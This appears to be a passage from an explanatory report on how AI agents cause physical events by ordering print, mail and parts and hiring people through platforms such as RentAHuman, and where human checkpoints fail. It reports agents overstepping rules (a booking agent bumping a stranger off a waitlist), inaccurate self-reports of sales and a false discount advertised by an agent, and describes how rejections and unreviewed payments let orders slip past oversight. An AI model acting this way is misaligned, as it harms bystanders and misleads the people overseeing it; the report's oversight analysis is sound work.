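# AI agents that order printing and hire people online: how they cause physical actions and where human oversight fails

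## From a written instruction to a physical event: the parts of the chain

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) connected to tools. It plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. People use agents to book travel, read email and arrange appointments. Unlike a chatbot, which responds when someone types a question, an agent receives resources such as internet access and personal information and then works on its own, often with nobody watching (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). How closely people supervise it depends on the product. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 for autonomy and browser agents at levels 4 to 5, where people intervene little.

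An agent has no body, but it can cause physical events by buying things and hiring people. For example, it can order leaflets from one website, hire someone through another to put them up, and pay both. A chain is a series of such orders, placed with separate services, that together produce one physical outcome. The agent gets only what the worker agrees to do, when the worker gets round to it, and learns the result only through the text or pictures it receives. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in claiming that, by hiring people, an agent gains all their physical capabilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others in person.

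Suppose the organiser of a neighbourhood concert tells an agent to publicise it for no more than $100. The agent designs a flyer, hires a local worker, has a printer send the worker 200 copies, receives photographs of the flyers on noticeboards, and releases the worker's pay. The task is harmless, and every part of it is an ordinary online purchase.

### How text becomes an order

Without tools, the model could only give the organiser a list of things to do, and the organiser would carry them out one by one. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this role as the model's "hands".

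A tool is software that the model has a description of, including its name, what it does, and the details it needs. A tool call is the model's structured request to use it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a person asking about the weather in Paris. The model replies with a call to a weather tool, giving Paris as the location. The developer's application runs the tool, which returns 25 degrees. The application sends that figure back to the model along with the original question and the call, and the model writes the answer that the person reads.

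Ordering flyers works the same way. The model writes a call to a printing tool with the artwork file, quantity, paper size and delivery address. Software passes the call to the printing company, whose system replies with an order number, a price and a delivery date. The software adds this reply to the conversation, and the model uses it to generate the next call. The model's plan is also text in the conversation, so the model can revise it after any reply.

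Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to building on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code carries out the request (for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do), and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit or a refusal. This matters for oversight because there is always ordinary software between the model's request and the printer's order book, and its developer can make it pause and ask a person. The pause is optional, and the loop works without it.

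The request may travel through an API, which lets one program send requests to another without using a web page. Each printer's API has its own format, so a developer writes separate code for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, reduces this custom work. A service runs an MCP server, the agent's software requests a list of the server's tools, and the model can then call any of them.

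Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers such calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and use them by itself. It states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST"). It also states that the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user. A connection with no human in it can therefore still conform.

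When a service rejects a request because a value is out of range or breaks a business rule, the standard recommends that the agent's software pass the error to the model so that the model can correct the request and retry. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but it also means that a printing company's automatic rejection may not stop the order. Unless a person is told about the rejection, the agent may submit a changed file or go to another printing company.

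The July 2026 version of the protocol also dropped sessions, so each request is now sent on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To link "open a basket" with "add 200 flyers", a printer's server issues a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. No such number links the printer's basket to a job on a task platform, and in the concert chain only the agent's own conversation contains both the basket and the job.

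Many services offer neither an API nor an MCP server, so the agent has to operate their web pages. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) notes that much useful work is still available only through web pages with no public API. In the procedure that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, the model asks for a screenshot, replies with a click at certain coordinates or some text to type, and receives a new screenshot. It can also put several actions in one reply, which can complete a multistep action in a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. Otherwise, an agent on a printing company's site could enter the quantity, accept the terms and press "pay" before anyone has looked.

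Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. If the agent instead placed a second order because the first seemed to fail, the organiser could end up with 400 flyers. In its guide to browser control, OpenAI advises developers to ask for approval before the agent makes changes and to check the saved result afterwards.

### What every chain contains

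Someone has to give the agent a goal, usually a loose one. "Publicise the concert" leaves the agent to choose the wording, the printer, the worker and the noticeboards. The agent also needs an account, because a printer or platform deals with a customer, not a model. The account may be the organiser's own or one set up for the agent. The chain then requires a payment, followed by an object, a hired worker or, as with the flyers, both.

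The last part is proof of completion. The agent cannot visit the noticeboard, so it relies on a delivery notice or a photograph. This makes it less able to check the work than a human customer, who could go and look.

Some services combine most of these parts. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, the agent connects through MCP or an API and posts a bounty, a paid task that workers apply for. The platform holds the money in escrow during the work. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that the worker uploads a photograph with a time or location stamp, the agent reviews it, and the agent's approval triggers the payment. If the model misjudges the photograph, the worker gets paid for flyers that nobody put up, or doesn't get paid for flyers that are on the wall.

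The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick, though the tasks on it included a real errand, collecting a registered package from a post office. The chain has the same parts in larger ventures, such as the shop and the café that the company Andon Labs gave agents to run.

### What counts as a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where a person sees a pending action and can stop it before it takes effect. In its framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents them as a way to make humans "meaningfully accountable" for agents. A confirmation prompt is a checkpoint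 if it shows the organiser the flyer, quantity, address and price, and the agent waits for a response. A prompt that shows only "Continue?" is a poor checkpoint because the person can't see the action.

An automatic filter can block an action without any person seeing it, so it is not human oversight, though people often count it as such. Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots that its computer-use tools return, looking for prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. When a classifier flags something, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. This may well catch things that a tired human would miss, but it does nothing to stop a mistaken order that involves no planted text.

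A log is a record of what the agent did. Model Context Protocol recommends that the agent's software keep one for audit and ask users to confirm sensitive operations. The organiser who reads the log on Sunday can find out why the flyers were wrong, but they are already up by then.

The hardest case is a person who handles one step without knowing its purpose. A worker on a task platform or someone at the printer can decline a job, but they judge only the task in front of them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 bounties from RentAHuman for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, and note that workers see task descriptions, "not upstream objectives". Workers also could not tell what sort of employer they had, because 300 of the 303 listings labelled the poster "human", including all 99 that arrived through an API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar say that some of those 99 may well have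 had a human behind them. Such a worker is a real check on the single task, and can refuse to trespass or to carry something suspicious. But they are a very weak check on the whole chain, and it would be a mistake to list them as its human in the loop.

### The concert, step by step

The prices below are illustrative and leave out platform fees. The worker's $30 is plausible, since Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker. Hiring comes before printing because the printer needs the worker's address.

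| Step | Illustrative price | Who sees what | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser states the goal and the $100 limit | None | The organiser sees the whole purpose | The organiser |
| The agent designs the flyer | None | The organiser sees it only on opening the file | The organiser, at no cost |
| The agent posts the bounty, picks an applicant and puts the fee in escrow | $30 | The platform and the worker see the task text and the fee | The organiser, if the software asks; the platform; the worker |
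| The agent orders 200 copies | $38, plus $9 delivery | The printer sees the artwork, the address and the payment details, but not the bounty | The organiser, if the software asks; the printer, until the press runs |
| A courier delivers the parcel | Included above | The courier sees a box and a label | In practice, almost nobody |
| The worker puts the flyers up | Included in the fee | The worker sees the flyers and the boards; passers-by see a flyer | The worker; a board's owner, usually only afterwards |
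| The worker sends photographs and the agent releases the fee | The $30 leaves escrow | The agent and the platform see the photographs | The organiser, if the software asks; the platform, if it holds the money back |

The total is $77, so the spending limit never comes into play.

Suppose the agent put the wrong date on the flyer. The printer's software may check the file's resolution and whether the payment clears, and both are fine. If somebody at the press reads the flyer, they see a concert on a Friday and have no reason to think it should be Saturday, and neither does the worker. The photographs at the end show 200 flyers with the wrong date on display, so the agent correctly releases the money. Four or five parties have handled the job and several could have refused it, but nobody asked the organiser, the only person who could have spotted the error.

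Looking at the flyer before ordering the printing would have fixed this at no cost. General advice puts the check at roughly the same point. In an earlier edition of its computer-use documentation, Anthropic told developers to have a human confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, including financial transactions and agreement to terms of service. But approving the payment alone might not be enough here, because an organiser who sees "$47 to a printer, approve?" will probably approve it.

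### Why physical steps are different

Once the flyers are up, the mistake affects people who never chose to use an agent, accepted its terms or saw a prompt. Some will turn up on Friday to a locked hall, and the owner of a noticeboard may not have wanted the flyer there.

Something similar has reportedly happened on a small scale. Tuquero recounts a case from August 2026 in which a man told his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another person from a waitlist, which moved its user up a place. The agent acted only on a computer, but the other person lost a chance to attend a class in person. This is a single, brief anecdote, but a confirmation prompt would have gone to the man who benefited rather than the person removed from the waitlist.

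The other difference is how much anyone can undo. An abandoned online basket costs nothing and may expire by itself, as the example basket in the MCP documentation does after 24 hours of inactivity. An order that the printer has accepted but not yet printed can perhaps be cancelled. After the press runs, the $38 is gone. A worker who has spent an afternoon on the job can't get that time back, and deserves the $30 even if the date on the flyer is wrong.

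Physical actions are sometimes easier to undo than digital ones, since a worker can take flyers down but nobody can recall a leaked password. But taking the flyers down is a new physical job, with another fee and another set of photographs, and it doesn't reach people who have already read one and noted the date.

Physical steps are slow, which leaves time to intervene. An agent can place both orders within minutes, but printing, delivery and the worker's task take days, and for most of that time a phone call would still be enough to fix a mistake. However, the organiser has to know about the mistake, and nothing in the loop of request and reply guarantees that anyone will tell them.

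## Ordering print, post and manufactured objects by software

The printer's cancellation rules determine how long the organiser has to catch a wrong date. Some companies let a customer cancel for months, while others allow no cancellation once printing starts, which may be the day the order is placed. Companies that print and post letters set these rules out in detail because they sell to software developers.

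### A letter from upload to delivery

PostalForm is a website that prints and posts documents, and it takes orders directly from AI agents. browse.sh's *PostalForm Send Mail*, a set of instructions that people can install for their agents, describes each step of an order. The agent uploads a PDF or sends the text of the letter, adds both addresses, and chooses options such as colour or certified post. It then requests a price, which is $3.40 for a one-page black-and-white letter. PostalForm's software checks the order at this point without charging anything. If something is wrong, the reply identifies the faulty field and suggests a correction.

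The agent submits an order and receives a request for payment. It pays from a digital wallet or with a card credential, then sends the same order again with proof of payment. After that, the agent mostly checks the order's status, which moves from "paid" through "printed" and "handed off" to "delivered".

Each order carries an ID that the agent makes up. If the agent sends an order twice with the same ID, PostalForm returns the first order and doesn't charge again, which would prevent the accidental second batch of flyers. But if the agent reuses the ID to send the same letter to a second person, PostalForm also returns the first order and doesn't send the second letter.

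PostalForm passes most letters to Lob or PostGrid, two companies that sell printing and mailing through an API. Lob picks a commercial printer from its network, and the printer hands the letters to the US Postal Service. The first people to handle a letter are normally the workers at the press, and the customer has already paid by then. These workers see sheets of paper, and the mail carrier sees an envelope.

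The time customers have to cancel an order varies widely between services. Lob lets them schedule mail up to 180 days ahead and cancel until the send date, although its software kit lists scheduling and cancellation as a premium feature. MCPBundles, which offers a connector between Lob and AI agents, warns that letters go out immediately unless the order includes a send date. PostalForm generally refuses to cancel or refund an order once printing has begun, and an express order placed before 10 a.m. Eastern can reach the post office the same business day.

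For the concert, a send date three days ahead would be a simple safeguard. The agent could finish its work in one go, and the organiser would still have time to check the flyer.

### Parts and other objects

Manufacturing services work in much the same way. A customer uploads a 3D design file, software measures the shape and quotes a price, and the service makes the part or, like the US marketplace Xometry, passes the job to an outside workshop. Software also checks the design for problems such as walls too thin to print or corners a cutting tool can't reach.

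A machined part usually gets more human attention than a letter, because somebody has to set up the machine and may measure the result. But that person sees only a shape and a list of dimensions, which don't show whether a bracket is for a bookshelf or something else.

A workshop that recognises a gun part by its shape can have a legal reason to refuse the order, whatever its own content rules say. US federal law treats the frame or receiver of a gun, its central part, as a firearm by itself, and a business that makes firearms for sale needs a federal licence. A test of wall thickness won't identify a frame or receiver, so the workshop needs a person who knows what to look for or software written for that purpose.

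### Whether a file prints and what it says

The automatic checks at mailing companies are also about production. An older copy of Lob's API specification lists errors for too few or too many pages, an oversized file and an address that fails verification. Even these checks have gaps. On PostalForm, an agent can pick a whole building from the address suggestions instead of a particular address inside it. The order passes the first check, but the address fails after the agent has paid, which leaves the order stuck.

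Lob's *Service-Specific Terms* (2026) state that the company "does not review or monitor mailpiece content" or the details on the cheques it prints. If somebody complains about a letter, Lob may suspend the customer's access until it is satisfied that the matter is resolved. This could stop further letters, but only after the person who complained has read the first one.

These companies have a good reason not to read the letters they send. Some contain medical and financial information, and most recipients would rather the printer's staff didn't read them. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of Stannp, another mailing company, give it and the postal carrier the right to open and inspect items to check that they comply with the rules, but this right does not oblige either of them to inspect anything.

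The rules are fairly strict. Stannp forbids customers to impersonate anyone, misrepresent their affiliations, or falsely imply that another person or body has endorsed the content, which would cover a letter in the name of a tax office. Customers must also own or have a licence for any trademarks they use, which would cover counterfeit branding. Lob's older *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) also bans false identities and attempts to mislead people about who sent something. The weakness is in enforcement, because the companies rely mostly on the customer's promise to comply and on complaints.

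### Where AI agents fit in the terms

Neither Lob's 2026 terms nor PostGrid's *Terms of Service* (2026) mention AI agents. Both companies treat anything done under an account as done by the customer. PostGrid holds the customer responsible for all activity, "whether or not authorized", and requires customers to be at least 18 and legally able to enter into a contract, conditions a model can't meet.

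Stannp's terms let a customer's "agents" use the account, meaning people who act for the customer rather than AI agents. The terms also ban any "robot" or "automated query program" on the platform, but a separate clause licenses customers to connect their own software through the API. On a plain reading, an AI agent may order postcards through the API but might break the rules by ordering the same postcards through the website. The ban was probably meant to stop data scraping.

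Lob's 2021 policy has a similar problem. It prohibits using "automated means, such as bots" to access its services, even though Lob sells automated ordering. Zapier's *Lob MCP* advertises a connection that lets a user type "Send letter in Lob" to an AI agent.

An agent that places an order can also commit its user to a legal declaration. Each time a Stannp customer marks a campaign as marketing mail, they issue a tax-exemption certificate covering recipients in California, New York and Pennsylvania, and certify under penalty of perjury that the order qualifies. A model filling in the order may treat "marketing mail" as just another option. Whether a court would hold the user to the certification depends on the law on responsibility, but Stannp's terms are clearly meant to bind the user.

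The newer services for agents do discuss human approval. PostalForm's *agent-mail-mcp*, a guide and software package for developers, recommends a checkout page where the owner reviews the document, addresses and price before paying. It also lets agents pay directly, but tells developers to do this only with the owner's explicit approval and a spending limit enforced outside the model's prompt. The advice is sensible, but PostalForm cannot see whether the owner approved anything. The company describes the package's own confirmation setting as a soft guard and "not proof of human payment approval".

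A rival service, PostAgent, puts its warning in the text that the model reads. According to *PostAgent MCP server*, its direct-payment tool's description tells the agent to use the tool only after the user has confirmed the recipient, sender, content and price. A well-behaved model will probably comply, but the safeguard depends on the same model that might have made the mistake. By contrast, Pkg Stats' *lob-mcp* describes a connector with a preview step and a cap on the number of pieces. A cap in ordinary code still works when the model has misunderstood its instructions.

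Identity checks differ even more. PostAgent requires the payer to verify their identity before a bulk mailing of up to 500 letters, but Glama, a directory of such tools, calls the bulk feature "effectively broken" because customers cannot complete the verification. ClawHub's *Moltpost* describes a postcard service with no registration, API key or account. Such a service would struggle to suspend a customer after a complaint, since the customer can pay for another postcard.

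ClawHub, a catalogue of add-ons for agents, scans what it lists. It passed Moltpost but marked *Send real Document in the Mail via PostalForm* as suspicious because of "sensitive or high-impact capabilities", though both add-ons send physical post for real money. Such a scan is a poor guide to which service is more likely to send something it shouldn't, but it may help a user decide what to install.

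### What paper adds

People often take a letter more seriously than an email with the same words. They distrust unexpected emails, and their mail software filters many of them out. A printed letter arrives with a letterhead and postage, so the reader tends to assume that somebody decided to send it. A badge or a notice on a door has a similar effect. Most people who see "Hall closed on Saturday" will go home without asking who printed it.

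Certified and registered post creates a record that a letter was sent or received. Agent Community's *PostBridge AI* describes a service that sells such letters to agents in five countries, and says that they "carry legal weight". On PostalForm, certified post with a return receipt raises the price of a one-page letter from $3.40 to $14.40. That is still a small sum for a letter that the recipient may feel obliged to answer, perhaps after paying a lawyer to read it.

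The recipient normally cannot tell that software ordered the letter. Stannp puts its own marks on each item, but these identify the mailing company. Customers who use Lob's service for targeting advertisements may not refer to Lob in the mailing. Even a "printed by Lob" mark would be little evidence that software placed the order, because people order through Lob too.

The risk from letters ordered by software shouldn't be exaggerated, since people throw away plenty of post unread. At $3.40 each, a thousand letters also cost $3,400, while a thousand emails cost almost nothing. This price limits bulk misuse better than any of the content rules do, but it does much less to prevent the misuse of a single letter to one person.

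### The AI Village merchandise contest

The best-documented case of agents using print services is a contest in the AI Village, a public project in which several models each operate a computer and talk in a shared chat. AI Digest, which runs the project, describes the contest in *Create your own merch store*. In the summer of 2025 it told four of the models to open merchandise shops and compete for the most profit. The agents designed products and listed them on Printful, a print-on-demand company. Printful makes an item only after a shopper buys it, so the agents didn't have to pay for stock in advance.

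AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) includes the organiser's results from the agents' Printful accounts. The last column below shows the results given instead in AI Digest's own summary of the contest, which another Claude model wrote.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Orders in the model-written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 8 |
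| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | None, as it "never successfully listed a single product" |

The organiser's figures are the ones to use, because the agents had been misreading their accounts or not checking them. Opus overestimated its orders and o3 put its own at zero. The summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, seems to have repeated their mistakes. These mistakes did not lead to stocking errors, as they would for a human shopkeeper, because Printful was counting the orders.

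Together the shops made $255 on 44 orders in about three weeks, with a good deal of human help. The organiser supplied his own details for the steps that required a human. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out, for both Claude models. Opus spent more than 75 minutes trying to get a "Create store" button to work before a viewer pointed out that the shop's name was too long. Gemini blamed a long series of problems on software bugs, but AI Digest's human editors put most of them down to its own misclicks in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Staff had to step in to get Gemini working again.

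Other viewers invented market news, including a boom in squirrel merchandise and a subsidy for Japanese bears, and Gemini dropped its planned design to make a bear T-shirt instead. The result was harmless, but strangers in a chat had changed what a company would print. The organisers later closed the chat to humans for most of the contest.

After the contest ended, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts were on sale in only one size, and one buyer had bought an extra-small shirt that they couldn't wear. The agents hadn't understood that they had to click each size separately. When Opus tried to fix this, it left a shirt available only in 5XL. Printful's software stopped Gemini from pricing a shirt below the cost of making it, which is easy to check. But selling only one size was not grounds for rejection, and the shirt printed without a problem.

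Opus also advertised its shop with more than 25 online articles, some of which promoted a 38.5% "mystery discount". o3 went through the checkout, found no such discount, and published an article saying so. A printer that inspected every design would still have missed this, because the false claim was in the advertising, not in the designs.

The contest shows that agents could design products and get a factory to make and ship them to paying customers. It is weaker evidence that they could do business with strangers. Opus's first sale was of AI Village stickers, and at least one buyer was in the project's chat, so a fair share of customers may have been fans. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so their trouble with buttons is a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

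There is less evidence about letters. Browserless' *PostalForm Send Mail* (2026), a later copy of the ordering instructions, comes from an agent's live session on PostalForm's website, so at least one agent has navigated the site. But the details that browse.sh marks as verified, such as prices and error messages, don't show whether a letter ever arrived. *Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol Gives AI Agents a Way to Spend Money* lists PostalForm among the services that agents could pay when the payment system launched in March 2026, but how many agents use it, and for what, is unknown.

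### DNA synthesis, where the seller also checks the buyer

Companies that make DNA to order use a stricter system. A laboratory submits a sequence online, much as the organiser uploads a flyer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare the sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If the sequence raises a concern, specialist staff follow it up before accepting or refusing the order, and may ask what the work is for, which hardly any other online shop does.

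Much of this screening is voluntary. The consortium's protocol applies only to companies that choose to join, and the US health department's 2023 guidance is a set of recommendations. Export controls and US rules on dangerous pathogens are binding, but they cover particular materials and don't require every company to screen every order.

The White House's 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening was meant to close this gap by requiring federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The UK's October 2024 guidance was also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which will have no force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. Because the American and European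 rules are both under revision, a company or laboratory in late 2026 needs to check the current text before assuming that screening is still optional.

Printers could copy only part of the screening that DNA companies do. Software can compare a DNA sequence with a list of harmful ones, and some photocopiers can recognise banknotes because their designs are also known in advance. But there is no list of harmful letters, and a forged letter from a tax office looks like a genuine one. Checking the customer would be easier to copy, as PostAgent's unfinished rule for bulk mailings suggests. However, a company selling a letter for $3.40 would lose money if someone had to ring the customer about a worrying order, whereas a company selling custom DNA can afford the call.

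## Hiring people through task platforms

After a printer delivers 200 flyers, the concert organiser still needs somebody to put them up, and can hire that person through a task platform. The worker always reads the order before carrying it out, which doesn't always happen at a mailing company. How well this works as a safeguard depends on what the platform tells the worker and how badly they need the money.

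### Platforms built for human customers

Taskrabbit deals mostly in local jobs such as assembling furniture. A client describes the job, compares workers (called Taskers) by price and reviews, and picks one. The Tasker does the work and reports the hours, and Taskrabbit charges the client's card. The client can usually see the finished work in person and doesn't need a photograph of it. A Taskrabbit worker was involved in the best-known early test of a model getting help from a hired person, which was done with GPT-4 in 2023.

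Fiverr and Upwork are mainly for work delivered online, such as logos and translations. Customers on Fiverr usually buy a service that a freelancer has listed at a set price, while customers on Upwork usually post a job and receive proposals from freelancers. For fixed-price work, the customer pays into escrow at the start, which protects each side if the other disappears. The platform releases the money once the customer accepts the work, and it treats the work as accepted if the customer doesn't respond for long enough.

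An agent with its user's login could use the same pages. Mehta and Deshkumar rate Fiverr and Upwork as only partly accessible through an API, so the agent would probably have to click through much of the process as a human customer does.

Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* make the client responsible for defining the task and for "selecting or otherwise approving their Tasker", even if the client uses a feature that speeds up the choice. The clause is about Taskrabbit's own features, but a client who let an outside agent choose would have a hard time arguing that the choice was somebody else's. Taskrabbit also disclaims any role in supervising or monitoring the work, which leaves that to the client, who may not be paying attention after handing the job to an agent.

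Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for short online tasks, has let customers post tasks through an API for many years. Its rules bar customers from asking workers for an email address or phone number and from using tasks to generate "referred" visits to websites. These rules work equally well whether a person or a program posted the task, and they would have excluded some of the listings that later appeared on RentAHuman.

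### How an agent hires someone on RentAHuman

Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The platform resembles Fiverr and Upwork, but its founders designed it for AI agents as the customers.

An agent can open its own RentAHuman account with a name and an email address. The platform's developer guide calls this the fastest route and says it needs no human operator. Alternatively, the agent can request a pairing code, which a person types into the website to link the agent to their account. Pairing at least ensures that somebody knows the account exists, but it is optional.

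To post a bounty, the agent sends a title, a description, a price and the number of workers it wants, up to 500. One example in the guide offers $35 for collecting a package from a post office. People apply, and the agent reads the applications and accepts one. It can also skip the advertisement and hire a particular person in a single step. Bookings made directly with an API key are confirmed immediately, with no pending stage in which the organiser might notice them. Every reply from the platform includes the next call to make, which helps the agent finish the job but makes it less likely to stop and ask anyone.

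The customer decides what counts as proof. The guide gives the example of a $200 job for ten product photographs, each at least 3,000 pixels square, on a white background. Software can measure the size of an image, and a model can probably judge the background. It is harder to tell from a photograph whether a noticeboard is the one outside the library or one the worker has at home.

On a standard account, the agent receives a link to a payment page run by Stripe, and the money goes into escrow. Enterprise customers pay only after they confirm that the work is complete. The payment page could be a useful checkpoint if the organiser opens it and it shows the task as well as the price. But API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the service, also describes payment in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a wallet with spending controls. A funded wallet may let an agent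 hire people without sending anyone to a payment page.

RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the company's home page, tells customers to review the proof, approve the work and then release the money. According to the developer guide, the worker is paid even if the customer does nothing. In its photography example, the deadline is 1 April and the payment is released on 3 April. A dissatisfied customer can open a dispute, which freezes the payment until an administrator reviews it.

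This default is good for the worker, who still gets paid if the agent crashes or loses track of the job. An organiser who wants to walk round the noticeboards before the worker is paid must do so within two days.

A rival marketplace, GetterDone, advertises stricter controls. It says that users must tell the agent in chat that they approve each paid action, and that its servers enforce per-task and daily spending caps. The caps are probably more reliable than the confirmations, because GetterDone can track spending itself but has to trust the agent's software to report what the user typed.

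### The 303 listings

Most of what outsiders know about the tasks on RentAHuman comes from the 303 bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. These were all the publicly visible listings on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the site launched. RentAHuman's servers give each poster an ID whose prefix shows how the poster connected. People or programs posted 204 of the bounties through the website, 52 with an API key and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two groups, 99 bounties (32.7%) in total, programmatic.

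They describe 32.7% as a lower bound, because a bot using the website looks like an ordinary user. It is a lower bound for posting by software of any kind, but not for posting by autonomous agents, since a human may have directed some of the 99 postings. The number of bounties that an agent thought of and posted by itself could therefore be well below 99, or above it.

The timing of the posts suggests that software was at work. The median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes on the website. One MCP account posted 20 bounties under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were also near-duplicates. A person is unlikely to have typed all this by hand. But the timestamps would look the same whether a person told an agent to post 20 jobs or the agent decided to post them by itself, with no human who wanted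 the jobs done.

Some bounties gave 127.0.0.1 as the address where workers should send their results, but that address always refers to the computer using it. Mehta and Deshkumar see this as a sign of a closed loop, in which software posts the task and reads the answer with no human involved. The address does suggest that software wrote the listing. However, a worker who followed the link would have sent the answer to their own machine, so this part of the loop can't have worked as published. Other listings from the same system used web addresses that could have worked.

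The median pay of $25 per worker also needs careful interpretation because it mixes fixed fees with hourly rates, which made up 13.5% of the bounties. It excludes two joke listings at about a million dollars each. More than a third of the listings offered under $10.

Two coders then read all 303 bounties separately, marked those they considered relevant to security, and sorted these into six classes:

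- reconnaissance and verification (12)
- creating accounts for somebody else (8)
- manipulating social media (5)
- referral and promotion fraud (5)
- standing in for another person at work (4)
- help with one-time login codes (1)

Several of these are plainly bad. One poster wanted workers to create email accounts in bulk, and another offered $60 an hour for someone to attend job interviews using another person's profile. The reconnaissance class is much less convincing. Seven of its 12 bounties were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that such a call looks harmless whatever larger plan it serves. That is true of any call to a library, so it doesn't show that these calls were reconnaissance.

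The six classes add up to about 12% of the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abusive work in roughly 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform for human customers. The definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't show that RentAHuman had less abuse, but it also gives no reason to think that a marketplace built for agents attracted an unusual amount.

Their larger claim is that RentAHuman lets software buy physical action. The platform does offer this, but the data contain few examples of it. They report that 91.7% of the tasks allowed remote work and that only 14 required someone to be in a particular place. Most of the abuse they found, such as creating accounts and following social media pages, was work that people have been buying online for years.

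### Figures that do not fit together

Several numbers in the study contradict each other. Three of them have a fairly likely explanation:

| Figure in the study | The conflict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 295 of 303 bounties (97.4%) filled or partly filled | 168 bounties were still open, and customers had cancelled 50 | 295 is the number of worker places filled, or 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer, although a breakdown by channel puts the rate at 0.8% |
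| 50,953 applications | The figures for web, API and MCP add up to 29,953 | 29,953 is right, since it matches the application rate of 5.3% that the study also gives |
| 14 on-site tasks, or 8.3% | 14 out of 303 is 4.6% | The percentage covers only the 168 open bounties |

The reported agreement between the coders is also too high. Mehta and Deshkumar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The formula is κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of listings the coders agreed on and c is the share they would have agreed on by chance. The coders disagreed on 24 of the 303 listings, so p is 0.92. With that many disagreements, kappa can't exceed 0.84, and it reaches that only if each coder marks about half of the listings as relevant to security.

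The coders marked far fewer than half of the listings. Two people who both consider most listings harmless will often agree by chance, which raises c and lowers kappa. If each coder marked 51 listings, kappa would be about 0.72. That is still respectable agreement, so the error doesn't invalidate the study, but it makes the classification look more certain than it was.

In their limitations section, Mehta and Deshkumar note that the data spans 14 days, that 57.1% of the bounties date from launch week, and that they couldn't see private messages between customers and workers. They call their counts of abuse "indicative rather than definitive". The concentration in launch week matters most for anyone using the study in late 2026, because the programmatic share of new bounties had already fallen to 24.3% after 9 February.

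### Seven rules for screening tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar also asked whether simple software could have caught the abusive listings. They wrote seven rules, each a search for certain words or a numerical threshold, and ran them on the same 303 bounties:

| What the rule looks for | Bounties flagged | Judged abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
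| Contact or payment outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| One-time codes or ways round a login | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many worker places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Paid follows on social media | 5 | 5 |
| At least one of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The test that produced only one false positive was too easy. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after finishing their labels, which they say prevented circularity. This mostly kept the rules from influencing the labels, although they re-examined two borderline bounties that the rules had caught and counted both as abusive. But the labels could still influence the rules, because someone who has read 303 listings and knows which ones are bad can write rules that pick those out. A proper test would use bounties from a later month that they hadn't seen. They also didn't count obvious spam and test posts as false positives.

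The other problem is that the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive bounties, when the six classes contain only 35. The real number is probably 33, since two bounties appear in two classes each. If those are the only abusive ones, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms, or about one in three. The rule about many places at a low price probably explains the gap, because it alone accounts for 34 of the supposed abuse cases. It would also flag legitimate bounties, such as one from a university that wants 200 people to fill in a short survey.

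Screening still makes sense. A platform could remove requests for bulk email accounts without losing worthwhile business, and RentAHuman apparently wasn't removing them at the time. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend the rules only as a minimum, and point out that a poster could reword a listing or split a large job into small ones.

The concert job would pass all seven rules despite the wrong date, because it offers one worker $30 to put up flyers.

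### A cold drink in Barcelona

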